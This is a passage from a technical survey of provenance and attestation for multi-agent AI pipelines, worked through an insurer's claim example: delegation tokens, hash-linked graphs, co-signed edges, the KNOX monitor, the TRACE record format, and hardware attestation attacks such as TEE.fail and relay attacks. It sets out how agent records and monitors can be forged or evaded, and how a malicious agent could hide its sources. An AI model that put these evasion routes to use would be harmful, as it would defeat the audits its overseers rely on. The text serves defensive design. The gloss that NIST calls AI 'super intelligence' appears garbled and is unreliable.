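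In AIP, a signature from A on block 1 would show that A delegated the task to B. Prakash says that each agent signs its own block, but in the worked example the tool server looks up only the first signer's public key. In Biscuit's ordinary blocks, the signing key travels with the token, so anyone who holds the token can add a block and put any agent's name in it. If AIP leaves this unchanged, block 1 shows only that someone with A's token, possibly a thief, delegated the task to B.

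Even a genuine signature from A would cover only the task, not the result. B could fetch the invoice for claim 4471, then attach the same token to text it had prepared for claim 4480. To rule this out, a record would have to tie B's exact output to A's exact request, so some designs have both companies sign each link.

### Whether agents need new standards

In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the candidates included OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. NIST also asked how to audit agents and limit the damage from prompt injection.

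NIST received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that the field is divided between adapting existing standards and breaking with them more radically, and that more people favour adapting. NIST has published a summary of the comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's new official term for AI).

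NIST has also published two posts on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the August post, in which NIST warned that shared passwords, permanent tokens, broad access and too many requests for human approval would bring back old security problems. In October, NIST set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal, temporary access, and leave a record that it can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

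The main argument for adapting existing standards is that companies already use them. South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens, and that verifiable credentials would need an equivalent that works at scale. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies WIMSE and OAuth to agents rather than defining new protocols. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft as a basis for its own work.

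*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, would require services to check the whole delegation chain, reduce permissions at every step and obtain the delegator's consent.

Supporters of new standards argue that login systems run by one organisation don't work well between many. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a framework that uses DIDs and verifiable credentials. Vouched, an identity company, donated the specification in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) says that companies could verify each other's agents without arranging it beforehand. Early demonstrations have covered agents making purchases for consumers.

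Both camps include companies that sell identity products, and their designs overlap. The lowest of KYA-OS's three levels accepts existing OpenID Connect identifiers, and AIP uses ordinary signed web tokens for a single delegation. South and colleagues suggest putting a verifiable credential inside an agent's OpenID token.

The insurer and its five known suppliers could probably start with token exchange, since they can agree once on whose server to use. Agreeing on a server would be harder if B hired a new subcontractor for each batch of invoices. Tokens that B can narrow offline would then save a good deal of work, but somebody would still have to check that each subcontractor was a real company.

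Neither approach is common in products yet. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable delegation chain. Dalugoda cites *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

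## Linking tokens by hash into a composition graph (2026)

A composition graph ties each output to the records behind it by putting the hash of each earlier token inside the next one.

### The graph for claim 4471

Take agents A to D and leave out model M, whose token would only add one more hash to B's. The companies build the record in three steps:

1. A writes a token with its instruction for claim 4471, signs it and hashes the result.
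2. B reads the invoice and C scores the claim for fraud. Each puts the hash of A's token in its own token, then signs and hashes that.
3. D puts both of those hashes in its token, along with its recommendation, and signs it.

The finished graph might look like this (the hashes are made up and cut to four characters):

| Token | Main claim | Builds on | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the invoice and score the claim | Nothing | 3f9a |
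| B | Invoice total is $4,800 | 3f9a | c71d |
| C | Fraud score is 2 out of 100 | 3f9a | 5be2 |
| D | Pay $4,800 | 5be2, c71d | e40b |

Suppose somebody later changes the total in B's token to $48,000, so that the token's hash becomes 18f6. Which checks fail depends on who made the change:

| Check | An outsider edits token B | Company B edits it and signs again |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures of A, C and D | Pass | Pass |
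| Signature of B | Fails | Passes |
| Links from B and C to A | Pass | Pass |
| Link from D to C | Passes | Passes |
| Link from D to B | Fails | Fails |

The last check fails in both cases because D's token still contains c71d, and B can't change that without D's key. If B and D work together, they can replace both tokens and every check will pass. Only a copy of D's original hash, e40b, would reveal the replacement, so the insurer should store that hash when the report arrives.

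The verifier in *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) also depends on a trusted root hash. It compares the evidence for a case with a root hash recorded when the evidence was preserved, so its result is meaningless if an attacker controls that root.

Each token also links only to earlier tokens. The insurer cannot find the others from A's token, because A signed it before they existed. If A had sent the invoice to a second reader and ignored its answer, the insurer could not tell from D's token.

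### Three ways to sign a path

Liu and Yu compare three constructions for a path in which each component delegates to the next, such as A to B to M.

In a signed linked list, each record contains the hash of its parent's record, and the company that issues the record signs the whole record. Checking the path takes one hash and one signature check per step.

The Merkle variant replaces that single hash with the root of a Merkle tree over every record in the path so far. The host of M could then prove that A's record was in the path without handing over all the records in between. Liu and Yu don't test this use. Their verifier always checks the complete path, and in that case the tree adds a consistency check but no new signer.

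The co-signed graph adds the parent's signature whenever work passes from one company to another. For the edge from A to B, it works like this:

```
B'    =  B's record, with its list of edge signatures left empty
t     =  Canon(domain tag, SHA-256(Canon(A's record)), B')
edge  =  Sign(A's key, t), Sign(B's key, t)
```

Canon is the canonical encoding. The domain tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from presenting the signature as part of another protocol. The list of signatures has to be empty in B' because a signature can't cover itself. Once both companies have signed t, B adds the two signatures to its record and signs the completed record.

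B' contains every other field of B's record, including the hash of its output. A therefore signs after B has done the work, and A's signature covers a specific result for a specific instruction. The delegation tokens lacked this link. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth's "act" field and proposes an ordered list of delegation records to go with it.

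The extra signature requires A to be online when B finishes, and the delegation fails if A refuses or doesn't answer. In the insurer's pipeline, B's text goes to D, so A would be signing the hash of something it might never see. A could also refuse to sign a record that made its own instruction look careless. When both agents belong to the same company, that company's signature is enough.

### Five ways to falsify a graph

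Liu and Yu test their designs against five kinds of edit. Applied to the insurer's suppliers, they would look like this:

- **Orphan.** Somebody inserts a record for a component that nobody in the path called.
- **Splice.** Somebody removes B's record and links M directly to A, so that B seems to have had no part in the claim.
- **Transplant.** Somebody moves B's record from claim 4480 into the path for claim 4471.
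- **Ancestor revision.** After B has finished, A changes its instruction from "read the total" to "read the total and look for alterations", and B appears to have skipped a step.
- **Extra children.** A was supposed to hire one reader and hires forty, each with a valid record.

Detecting a splice requires, at minimum, a hash of the parent inside each signed record. Separate signatures are not enough because every remaining record is still valid. If someone removes B's record, M's record still contains B's hash, which doesn't match A's.

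Hashes can't catch the extra children, because none of the forty records is false. The verifier needs a limit that the parent has signed and a running count of that parent's children. That count is hard to keep across several companies, because if forty insurers each check one path, each counts only one child.

The signed depth in each record exposes missing ancestors, for example if somebody presents B's and M's records without A's. But the verifier can only check backward from the last record it receives. If somebody drops M's record instead, B's record becomes the last one, and its depth correctly matches the two records that remain. The reader would then seem to the insurer to have worked without a model.

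### When someone steals a key

All three constructions catch the first four edits as long as every key is secret. They differ when a thief has the child's key (here, company B's).

With a linked list, the thief can make a forged invoice reading look like part of A's job. He hashes any record of A's that he has seen, puts the hash in a new record and signs it with B's key. The verifier accepts the new record. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the thief can recompute the root too. With a co-signed graph, he also needs A's signature on t.

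Liu and Yu state this as a theorem about a game. The attacker receives the child's key and may collect genuine signatures from other companies on real edges. He wins if the verifier accepts an edge to a parent that never signed that edge. He wins with probability one against a linked list or the Merkle variant, but his chance against a co-signed graph is negligible as long as nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.

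The proof uses the fact that an accepted edge must carry A's signature on t. If A never signed t, the attacker either forged a signature or found a different input with the same hash, so that an old signature would fit. The theorem assumes that he can do neither.

However, the game counts anything A signs as authorised. If A's signing service approves every request that arrives with B's valid signature, the thief can ask for a co-signature. This doesn't count as winning the game, but the insurer receives the same false record. A's service would therefore have to keep a list of the tasks it had given to B and sign only one result for each. Even then, the thief might answer an open task before the real B did. Liu and Yu say their theorem covers only the creation of an edge, not whether the edge complies with any policy.

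Their analysis of other stolen keys shows how far the extra signature helps:

| Who has lost a key | What the thief tries | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Claim a parent that never agreed | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent | Rewrite its record after a child has cited it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company running several agents in a row | Rewrite the later records in its own part of the path | Accepted | Accepted |
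| Both parent and child | Invent an edge between them | Accepted | Accepted |

In the third row, suppose B's reader passes its text to a second B agent that checks the arithmetic. A thief with B's key can rewrite the second agent's record, since no other company signed that edge. He must do so before D puts the record's hash in its own token, because after that a rewritten record would not match the hash. Companies that hand work over quickly are therefore safer than ones whose records sit unused for a week.

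### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu ran 27,000 altered paths through their verifier, and it accepted none. They tested each of the five edits 1,000 times on each of the three designs, checking only the links. Then they repeated the first four edits with the full set of checks on signatures, expiry dates, output hashes and nonces.

This result confirms that the software applies its own rules. Liu and Yu acknowledge this and warn against reading the result as a bound on real attacks. If the programmer implemented a rule, a mutation that breaks it will fail every time, so running the test 1,000 times shows little more than running it once.

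They also ran a small live workflow on one laptop. A parent agent found a child through its Agent Card and sent it a task, the child called a tool over MCP, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the answer. Each condition had 30 tasks:

| Condition | Average time per task | Size of evidence | A false parent claimed with only the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
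| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed graph was 13.1 ms faster than the linked list, even though it needs an extra signature and an extra exchange with the parent. The difference is most likely due to chance variation in the model's speed. The model alone averaged 681.3 ms in the co-signed condition, and the 95th-percentile time in each condition was between 75 and 115 ms above the average. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the two designs, but they do show that each adds little to the model's response time.

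The direct timings are more useful for comparing the designs. Checking only the links took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. The abstract describes these as times per hop, but the body gives them as times at a depth of five. If the body is right, the co-signed graph takes about 100 microseconds per hop. The timings exclude checking the main signature on each record, so hashing probably accounts for most of the linked list's time, and signature checks for most of the co-signed graph's.

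In a third test, the parent's signer, the child's signer and the coordinator ran on separate Amazon servers in three data-centre zones. All 1,000 co-signed paths passed. Issuing the evidence took an average of 3.651 ms and complete verification took 5.015 ms. These times exclude encrypted connections, a managed key service and the model. The verifier also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and no record appeared when the parent refused to sign. Liu and Yu controlled all three servers, so the test does not show how the design works when the parent is a different company with its own outages and reasons to refuse to sign.

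### Records with two parents

Agent D needs both B's total and C's fraud score, so its record would have two parents. Liu and Yu report no test of such a record. They call their third design a directed acyclic graph, but each of their records names one parent, and the verifier follows one path from the root to the end.

The edge formula could probably be extended by having B and C each sign a version of t with the hash of their own record and the same draft of D's record. The depth check would need more thought. The graph for claim 4471 has four records, but each path through it has three, so a verifier that counted all the records it received would reject an honest graph.

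The graph would also need to define what an arrow means. D got its task from A and its material from B and C. B's signature on a link for material would show that B supplied a figure to D, but not that B had authority to assign D work.

*Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) gives an example of a task with two parents. A bank's risk agent assesses a portfolio while an outside agency's agent supplies a credit rating. The bank's compliance agent then signs a token that lists both tasks as parents, and a fourth agent makes the trade. Nennemann notes that OAuth's nested "act" field couldn't record both parents because each entry can hold only one other entry. The design is an individual draft that expired in August 2026 without a second version.

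The draft refers to parents by random identifiers instead of hashes. If D's token refers to B's by identifier, B could sign a second token with the same identifier and a total of $48,000. A verifier that had seen the first would reject the second as a duplicate. An insurer that received only the second couldn't detect the change from the reference in D's token, although D may include a hash of its input, which would reveal it. Companies could avoid the problem by recording every token in a shared ledger, which the draft recommends for regulated settings but doesn't require.

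Identifiers also make loops possible, because two companies could choose them in advance and name each other's tokens as parents. Under the draft, verifiers therefore have to search for cycles, with a suggested limit of 10,000 ancestors, whereas linking by hash makes this search unnecessary.

Neither method can make D list all its sources. Nennemann accepts that a malicious agent may leave out a parent to hide what influenced its output. For example, D could use C's fraud score but list only B as a parent.

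Alshammari and Bahsi offer a partial answer. Their verifier checks a finished case against a profile of the records and links it must contain. In their example, a human doctor opens a case, a doctor's agent orders a test, a laboratory agent reports the result and an insurance agent files the claim. The verifier distinguishes between a missing record, a missing link between two existing records, and records in the wrong order. An insurer could write a profile that requires every payment recommendation to link to a fraud score. D would then have to list C, but it could still leave out a source that the profile didn't mention.

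The prototype accepted a valid case and rejected all 13 altered versions, and the reasons it gave for each rejection included the correct one. It also accepted a second valid case made with the official A2A software. But both cases follow a single path, and Alshammari and Bahsi say they haven't tested competing paths.

### Why one root may not fix the arrows

A company might prefer to hash all the tokens for a claim into one Merkle tree and sign the root. This makes any later change to the tokens detectable, but it does the same for the arrows between them only if the hashed data includes those arrows.

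Suppose the four tokens contained only their main claims, and a separate diagram showed how they were connected. In one diagram, D draws on B and C. In another, A passes work to B, B to C, and C to D. Both diagrams use the same tokens and so have the same root, which means someone could swap one for the other after a dispute. Only the second diagram would show C seeing B's total before scoring the claim for fraud.

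Timestamps alone don't show what caused each event. In *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, Foldvik (2026) gives an example of two graphs whose four events happen in the same order but have different causes. Foldvik concludes that agents should record causes as they work, because nobody can reliably infer them later from the order alone.

One remedy, used in the worked graph, is for each token to contain the hashes of the tokens it builds on. Another is to give each arrow its own leaf. Alshammari and Bahsi's tree has one leaf for each event and one for each link, and a link's leaf contains the hashes of the two events and the type of relationship. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) similarly hashes records and relationships under different labels, so that a record can't be mistaken for a relationship even if the two contain identical bytes.

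In both designs, a leaf's position in the tree is only a convention that makes the root reproducible. Alshammari and Bahsi store the order of the work separately, as a number in each event. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes the same distinction for a recorder that stores events one after another. It treats the sequence as a standard way of writing down the graph, and two events with no path between them count as concurrent, whichever the recorder stored first.

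Foldvik's own model gives each event exactly one parent. His reason is that when a subagent returns a finished result, the calling agent usually can't tell which of the subagent's internal steps influenced its own next action. This makes sense for hidden steps inside another company's system, but it is less convincing for D, which received two messages from two companies and can easily list both as parents.

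His rule for joining two records would also cause errors when the records come from different companies, because it requires a subagent's first event to have a later time than the event that called it. If B's clock runs two seconds behind A's and B starts work within a second of A's call, B's record will appear to begin before the call, and the rule will reject a genuine graph. Nennemann's draft allows for a 30-second difference between clocks and relies mainly on the links to determine the order.

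### KNOX's two hashes

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses one hash for the records in its graph and another for the arrows. It presents a prototype of a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which regulators can examine an AI system before its release. A monitor inside protected hardware compares every tool call with a plan made before the agent saw any outside text. The monitor then allows or blocks the call and adds the outcome to the graph.

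The monitor first hashes the content of each record to get its measurement, m. It then adds the record to a chain:

c(i) = H(c(i−1) || seq(i) || m(i))

This is the rule for a TPM register with one addition, seq(i), the record's place in the run. The final value of c changes if somebody alters, drops or reorders a record. But the chain captures only content and order, so both diagrams above could produce the same chain. KNOX therefore computes a second hash, the structure root, over each record's type, its parent and the full set of branches. If an agent gave work to six subagents and somebody removed one branch, the structure root would no longer match.

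One hardware quote covers both values. A quote took 3.2 to 4.7 ms, so quoting each record separately in a graph of 100 records would take around 0.4 seconds. KNOX also creates a signing key inside the protected machine and includes its public half in the quote. Each ordinary signature with this key took about 0.1 ms.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with up to six tasks and six subagents on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Building and attesting the graph added less than 1% to the running time in every case. The baseline was the same work on the same protected hardware, so this figure excludes the overhead of the hardware protection.

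The monitor blocked every attempted tool call that departed from the plan, as one would expect from an exact comparison. The tools in the experiment returned only placeholder responses. Checking actions against privacy law was harder because it required a second language model as a judge. The judge detected all the forbidden disclosures by two of the agents and 81.8% of those by the third.

KNOX handles runs that end early better than a signed depth does. If a user stops a run or it exceeds a time limit, the monitor adds a record of the interruption, and the quote covers that record too. If the machine crashes before it can produce a quote, the verifier can treat the remaining records as an unfinished run. Someone who cut the last records from a complete graph would no longer have a valid quote for it, and could at best pass the rest off as unfinished.

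The insurer's suppliers could not adopt this design as it is. KNOX can attest to the whole graph because one monitor on one protected machine writes all of it, but no machine monitors the work of all five companies. KNOX's graphs are also trees. Their branches share no records and meet only at the root that started them, so a report that draws on two branches isn't linked to both.

### When order should not matter

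Sun and Evans (2026) take a more abstract approach in *Composable Attestation*. They list properties that a combined proof for many components should have, and suggest building it from Merkle trees, accumulators or combined signatures. An accumulator is a fixed-size value that represents a set and allows a short proof that something belongs to it. The paper has no implementation or measurements, so its usefulness depends on whether the properties hold and whether someone building a pipeline would want them.

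The central property is that someone can combine the proofs for two groups of components into the proof for both groups together:

A(S1 ∪ S2) = A(S1) ⊕ A(S2)

A(S) is the proof for a set of components S, and ⊕ is some way of combining proofs. When Sun and Evans' Merkle algorithm sorts the components by hash, it doesn't provide a ⊕ that produces the proof for a combined set from the proofs for its parts. Say the four components have hashes 1, 2, 3 and 4. One company holds 1 and 4, and its root is H(1, 4). The other holds 2 and 3, and its root is H(2, 3). The algorithm's root for all four is H(H(1, 2), H(3, 4)), which nobody can compute from those two roots. The companies would have to exchange the original hashes and compute the root from them. They could hash their two roots together, but then the result would depend on who held which component.

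The same problem affects the claim that a new component can join with little extra work. If its hash sorts to the front of the list, every other hash moves one place, which changes the pairs and therefore the whole tree. Accumulators are better suited to frequent additions.

Another property, which Sun and Evans call transitivity, is that if the proof for a larger system is valid, the proof for the smaller system inside it is valid too. In their equation, the smaller system's proof is correctly made and therefore valid by definition, so the property doesn't show that trust in the whole carries over to its parts. To check a part using the proof for the whole, a verifier needs an inclusion proof.

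Determinism means the same components always give the same proof. This makes changes easier to spot, but the signature around the proof would still need a timestamp or a nonce to prevent replay.

The tree algorithm has two smaller faults. When a level has an odd number of entries, it repeats the last one, so a list of three components gets the same root as a list that contains the third one twice. It also hashes components and pairs of hashes in the same way, so somebody could join two hashes end to end and pass off the result as a component. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) describes the usual remedy for the second fault, which is to put a 0 byte before each component and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes.

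Order independence matters most for a pipeline, meaning that the proof is the same whatever order the components come in. This suits an inventory. In the certification for B's reader, for example, it doesn't matter which covered part the assessor hashed first.

A sorted tree does not suit a record of events because it discards their order. C's score can inform the decision only if C scores the claim before D recommends payment. A sorted tree over two bare records, "C scored" and "D recommended", has the same root whichever came first. The value of a TPM register depends on order for this reason.

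A pipeline can still use both kinds of proof if each token includes the hashes of the tokens it builds on. The tokens then record the order of the work, so sorting them into a tree afterwards loses nothing. D's list of sources can also be sorted, because 5be2 and c71d support the same recommendation in either order. Fixing that order in advance ensures that two honest programs compute the same hash for D's token.

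## Tying the chain to hardware, and forged hardware evidence (2025–2026)

Every token in the graph for claim 4471 carries a company's signature, and company B keeps its signing key on a server it runs. An employee of B who wants to hide a mistake can copy the key and use it to sign a false record of what the reader released. The signature will be valid. If A's co-signing service approves whatever B sends, the record will also carry A's signature.

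### Keys that stay inside the protected memory

A TEE can put the key out of the employee's reach:

1. B's reader starts inside the TEE and creates a key pair. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
2. The reader hashes the public key and asks the processor for a report. The report has a spare field for data supplied by the program, and the hash goes there.
3. The processor signs the report, which now covers both the reader's measurement and the hash.
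4. The insurer looks up the measurement in its list of approved programs and checks that the hash matches the public key on B's tokens.

After that, an ordinary signature from this key shows that the approved program made the record. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* and the monitor in KNOX create their keys this way. If the reader restarts with a new key, it needs a new report.

The protection depends on what the approved program can do. If the reader includes a maintenance command that signs any text, the employee can use it, and the report will look the same because the approved measurement already covers that command. Someone therefore has to review the code before approving it. The employee could also give the reader an altered invoice, which it would read correctly and sign.

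### Tying one record to one report

Sokolov uses the term "action evidence package" for a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. He proposes that each record cite a recent attestation result by identifier and hash. B's record for claim 4471 might cite a result showing that B's server was running reader 3.2 at 09:14.

A citation in that direction is weak on its own, since the employee could write a false record and copy the hash of a genuine result into it. Sokolov's experiment reverses the link by including the hash of the recorded outcome, combined with the verifier's nonce, in the TPM's quote. If someone keeps the quote but changes the outcome, the check fails. He tested this as a fourth case in the emulator experiment described earlier, and his verifier rejected the forged outcome. He used a made-up record and reports no timings. He doesn't claim the technique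 is new, because Intel's SGX already had a field for this purpose.

The TPM will sign any hash that the machine's software gives it. The quote therefore links the record to a machine in a known state, but the verifier must still judge whether software in that state could submit a false hash.

The nonce also has to be sent when the server does the work. An investigator who starts in December can't send one for an invoice the server read in October. Somebody must have sent one in October, or the companies must have agreed to use timestamps or epoch identifiers instead, both of which Sokolov allows.

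Sokolov's verifier uses the record to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and separately classifies the hardware evidence as attested, contested or expired. He is most interested in the combination "authorised, contested". For claim 4471, this would mean that A did ask B to read the invoice, but the measurements from B's server didn't match version 3.2. He tested three of the nine possible combinations, because his sample record was always authorised.

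An auditor usually can't confirm the result by running the model again, because language models often sample words partly at random, and processors that add numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The quote shows that this text was tied to this machine state, but it doesn't show that the model would produce the text again.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an industry format for records of this kind. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it together, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). OPAQUE contributed it to the foundation in August 2026.

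The project has published a specification, a schema and sample records. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) calls the format a developer preview that may change before version 1.0. A record is a single Entity Attestation Token with these main fields:

| Field | What it records | Existing standard or format |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The agent's name | SPIFFE |
| model | Provider, model name, version and hash of the weights | AI bill of materials |
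| runtime | Type of hardware and measurement | RATS and EAT |
| policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | None listed |
| data_class | How sensitive the data was | None listed |
| tool_transcript | Hash of the tool-call history and number of calls | MCP and A2A |
| build_provenance | Builder, SLSA level and hash of the software | SLSA |
| appraisal | The verifier's verdict | EAR, an IETF draft |
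| transparency | Link to an entry in a public log | SCITT |
| cnf | The public key tied to the record | None listed |

The sample in AgenTrust's documentation has a signing time in June 2025 and a log entry dated June 2026, so a verifier with any sensible age limit would reject it. The mismatch is a slip in an example, but the model field is a more serious problem. The project says a reader can verify each field independently, yet the sample gives a weights hash for one of Anthropic's closed models. A company that calls that model over an API can't compute the hash, just as B can't compute one for model M.

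The sample also has no field for the text an agent released or for the hash of another component's record. Four agents would produce four separate records. The Linux Foundation says the first version is for current agent designs and that later versions could cover multi-agent systems.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the project's own software, a gateway between an agent and its tools. Before accepting any calls, the gateway puts a hash of its code, rules and settings into the hardware report. It then checks each tool call against the rules and, at the end of the session, signs a record with a key that never leaves the TEE. By October, these records followed version 0.2 of the format.

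How much a record proves depends on how the gateway was set up. In software mode, the gateway signs records without any hardware proof. In advisory mode, it logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks them. The automatic hardware setting tries a TPM before AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, so a machine with both a TPM and one of these TEEs could produce TPM evidence, which AgenTrust rates as medium assurance instead of high.

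In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) reports that the project's verifiers have checked genuine AMD evidence from a Microsoft Azure machine and genuine Intel evidence from a Google Cloud machine. The project had not tested the TPM route in the same way. He also says the record covers only the gateway. If the archive that holds the insurer's claim files returned a doctored invoice, the record would show an approved call to the archive but not the change to the invoice. The project plans to cover the tool's own server as well.

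Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, openly describes the business model. Anyone could produce the evidence with free software, and companies would sell the service of vouching for it, much as certificate authorities do for websites. He accepts that this could bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks. Download counts for Python packages include automatic installations by test servers, and one developer can account for hundreds. The figure suggests interest but doesn't measure how many companies produce TRACE records or how many refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. It is also unclear who will do the technical work. The foundation's statement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the foundation and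 OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

### Forged reports

All of these designs assume that only a genuine chip can sign a hardware report. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that break this assumption when the attacker has physical access to a server.

| Attack | Memory type | What the attack reached | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
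| Battering RAM | DDR4 | AMD SEV-SNP attestation, and protected memory in Intel SGX | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys inside AMD SEV-SNP machines | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Keysight (2025), an electronics test company, says the attack lets an attacker falsify attestation on AMD and read and write SGX memory on Intel. Intel says the first two attacks can both reach SGX attestation keys.

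TEE.fail matters most for pipelines like the insurer's because it works on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) say that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", or fully patched, so requiring the latest updates wouldn't have protected the insurer.

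With that key, an attacker can sign a report for any software on any machine. M's host could extract a key from one old server and use it to vouch for forty ordinary machines, without tampering with the server that B knows about.

Chuang and colleagues claim to have extracted attestation keys only from Intel systems, though Siddique writes that TEE.fail extracted them from AMD systems as well. On AMD, Chuang's team took signing keys from a standard cryptography library running inside a protected virtual machine. This is hardly better for company B, because the key that signs its records would be in such a machine. An attacker who took that key could sign false records while the machine's attestation reports remained genuine.

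Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel said in *TEE.fail*, a 2025 security announcement, that the research doesn't change its position. The affected Intel chips are the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD plans no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company.

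The weakness is in how Intel's server processors encrypt memory. Earlier SGX chips for PCs had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover as much as a terabyte, and it told the researchers that it can't change the encryption engine by updating the processor's internal code. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

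Attacks that need no physical access also appear occasionally. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP, and a flaw Google found in AMD's signature checks, listed under February 2025. Chip makers can usually patch software flaws, and a verifier can then refuse machines without the patch.

### Who has access to the server

The chip makers reasonably argue that they sell these features for data centres with guards and locked cages, where an outsider would struggle to tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues object that many services advertise TEEs as a way to avoid having to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines.

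How much this matters to the insurer depends on where M runs. If M's host rents machines from a large cloud provider, the host's staff probably can't physically access them, and an attack would need help from inside the data centre. If the host owns its servers, the company whose honesty B wants to check is also the one best placed to forge the evidence.

The evidence often doesn't show which case applies. The Ritual engineer points out that an Intel report from Google Cloud contains nothing signed by Google about the machine's location. Google publishes the firmware it uses, so anyone could run it at home and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft Azure adds a certificate showing that a machine is in Azure, but the processor's report measures a layer of Microsoft's software, so the customer's own system needs separate evidence.

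Intel has published a way to close this gap, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A data centre operator signs the identifier of each processor it holds, and a verifier rejects reports from processors without such a signature. If someone suspects a key has leaked, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, and the old endorsement no longer applies. When the forum post appeared, the scheme was optional and Intel hadn't released the tools for it.

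An endorsement is a company's statement about its own premises. M's host could sign for the servers in its back room as easily as Google could sign for a guarded data center, so the verifier also needs a list of operators it accepts. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter remedy, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. The verifier could then reject evidence signed with a key stolen from an unlisted server. But the list would also exclude small hosts until someone inspected their premises, and it conflicts with the older aim of letting a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself.

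### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A relay attack can deceive B without forged evidence. Suppose M's host has one protected server that runs M and forty cheap machines that run something else. B connects to a cheap machine and sends it a nonce. The cheap machine passes the nonce to the protected server, gets back a genuine, recent signed report, and hands it to B. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, so B sends the invoice, and the cheap machine reads it.

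The usual defence is to tie the evidence to the connection. The protected server creates a key pair for encrypted traffic and puts the hash of the public key in the report, as in the scheme for signing keys above. B encrypts the invoice with that public key. The cheap machine can relay the encrypted invoice, but it can't read it or write its own answer. The defence fails if the approved program would decrypt the invoice and pass it on to another machine, so whoever approves the program should also check for this.

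Some companies already build services like this. Cohere's documentation describes deployments that create encryption keys inside protected virtual machines, so that only encrypted traffic passes through the load balancer and the network. An Intel service issues a signed attestation token, and a proxy run by Cohere checks it.

Chuang and colleagues relayed NVIDIA's evidence by presenting a genuinely signed report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model interface that had no TEE protection but still passed NVIDIA's attestation. B normally relies on measured software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to that machine, but the researchers didn't need to run that software because they had forged the TDX report.

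Tying evidence to the connection would not have stopped these attacks, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that contains the hash of their own encryption key.

### Proofs from other sources

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which each part of an agent can have its own kind of proof, so the evidence doesn't all have to come from one chip maker. It treats the host as the main attacker, partly because some developers of supposedly autonomous agents have impersonated their own agents for money.

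In VET, which stands for Verifiable Execution Traces, an Agent Identity Document describes the agent's configuration and names the proof required for each part. For a version of B's reader that also looks up repair prices and runs a small model of its own, the choices might be:

| Part of the reader | Kind of proof | Who or what the insurer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Call to M over the internet | Web Proof | The notary and M's host |
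| Lookup of public repair prices | TEE proxy | The chip maker, whoever can reach the hardware, and the price service |
| Small model run by B | TEE or a mathematical proof of the computation | The hardware in one case, the proof system in the other |

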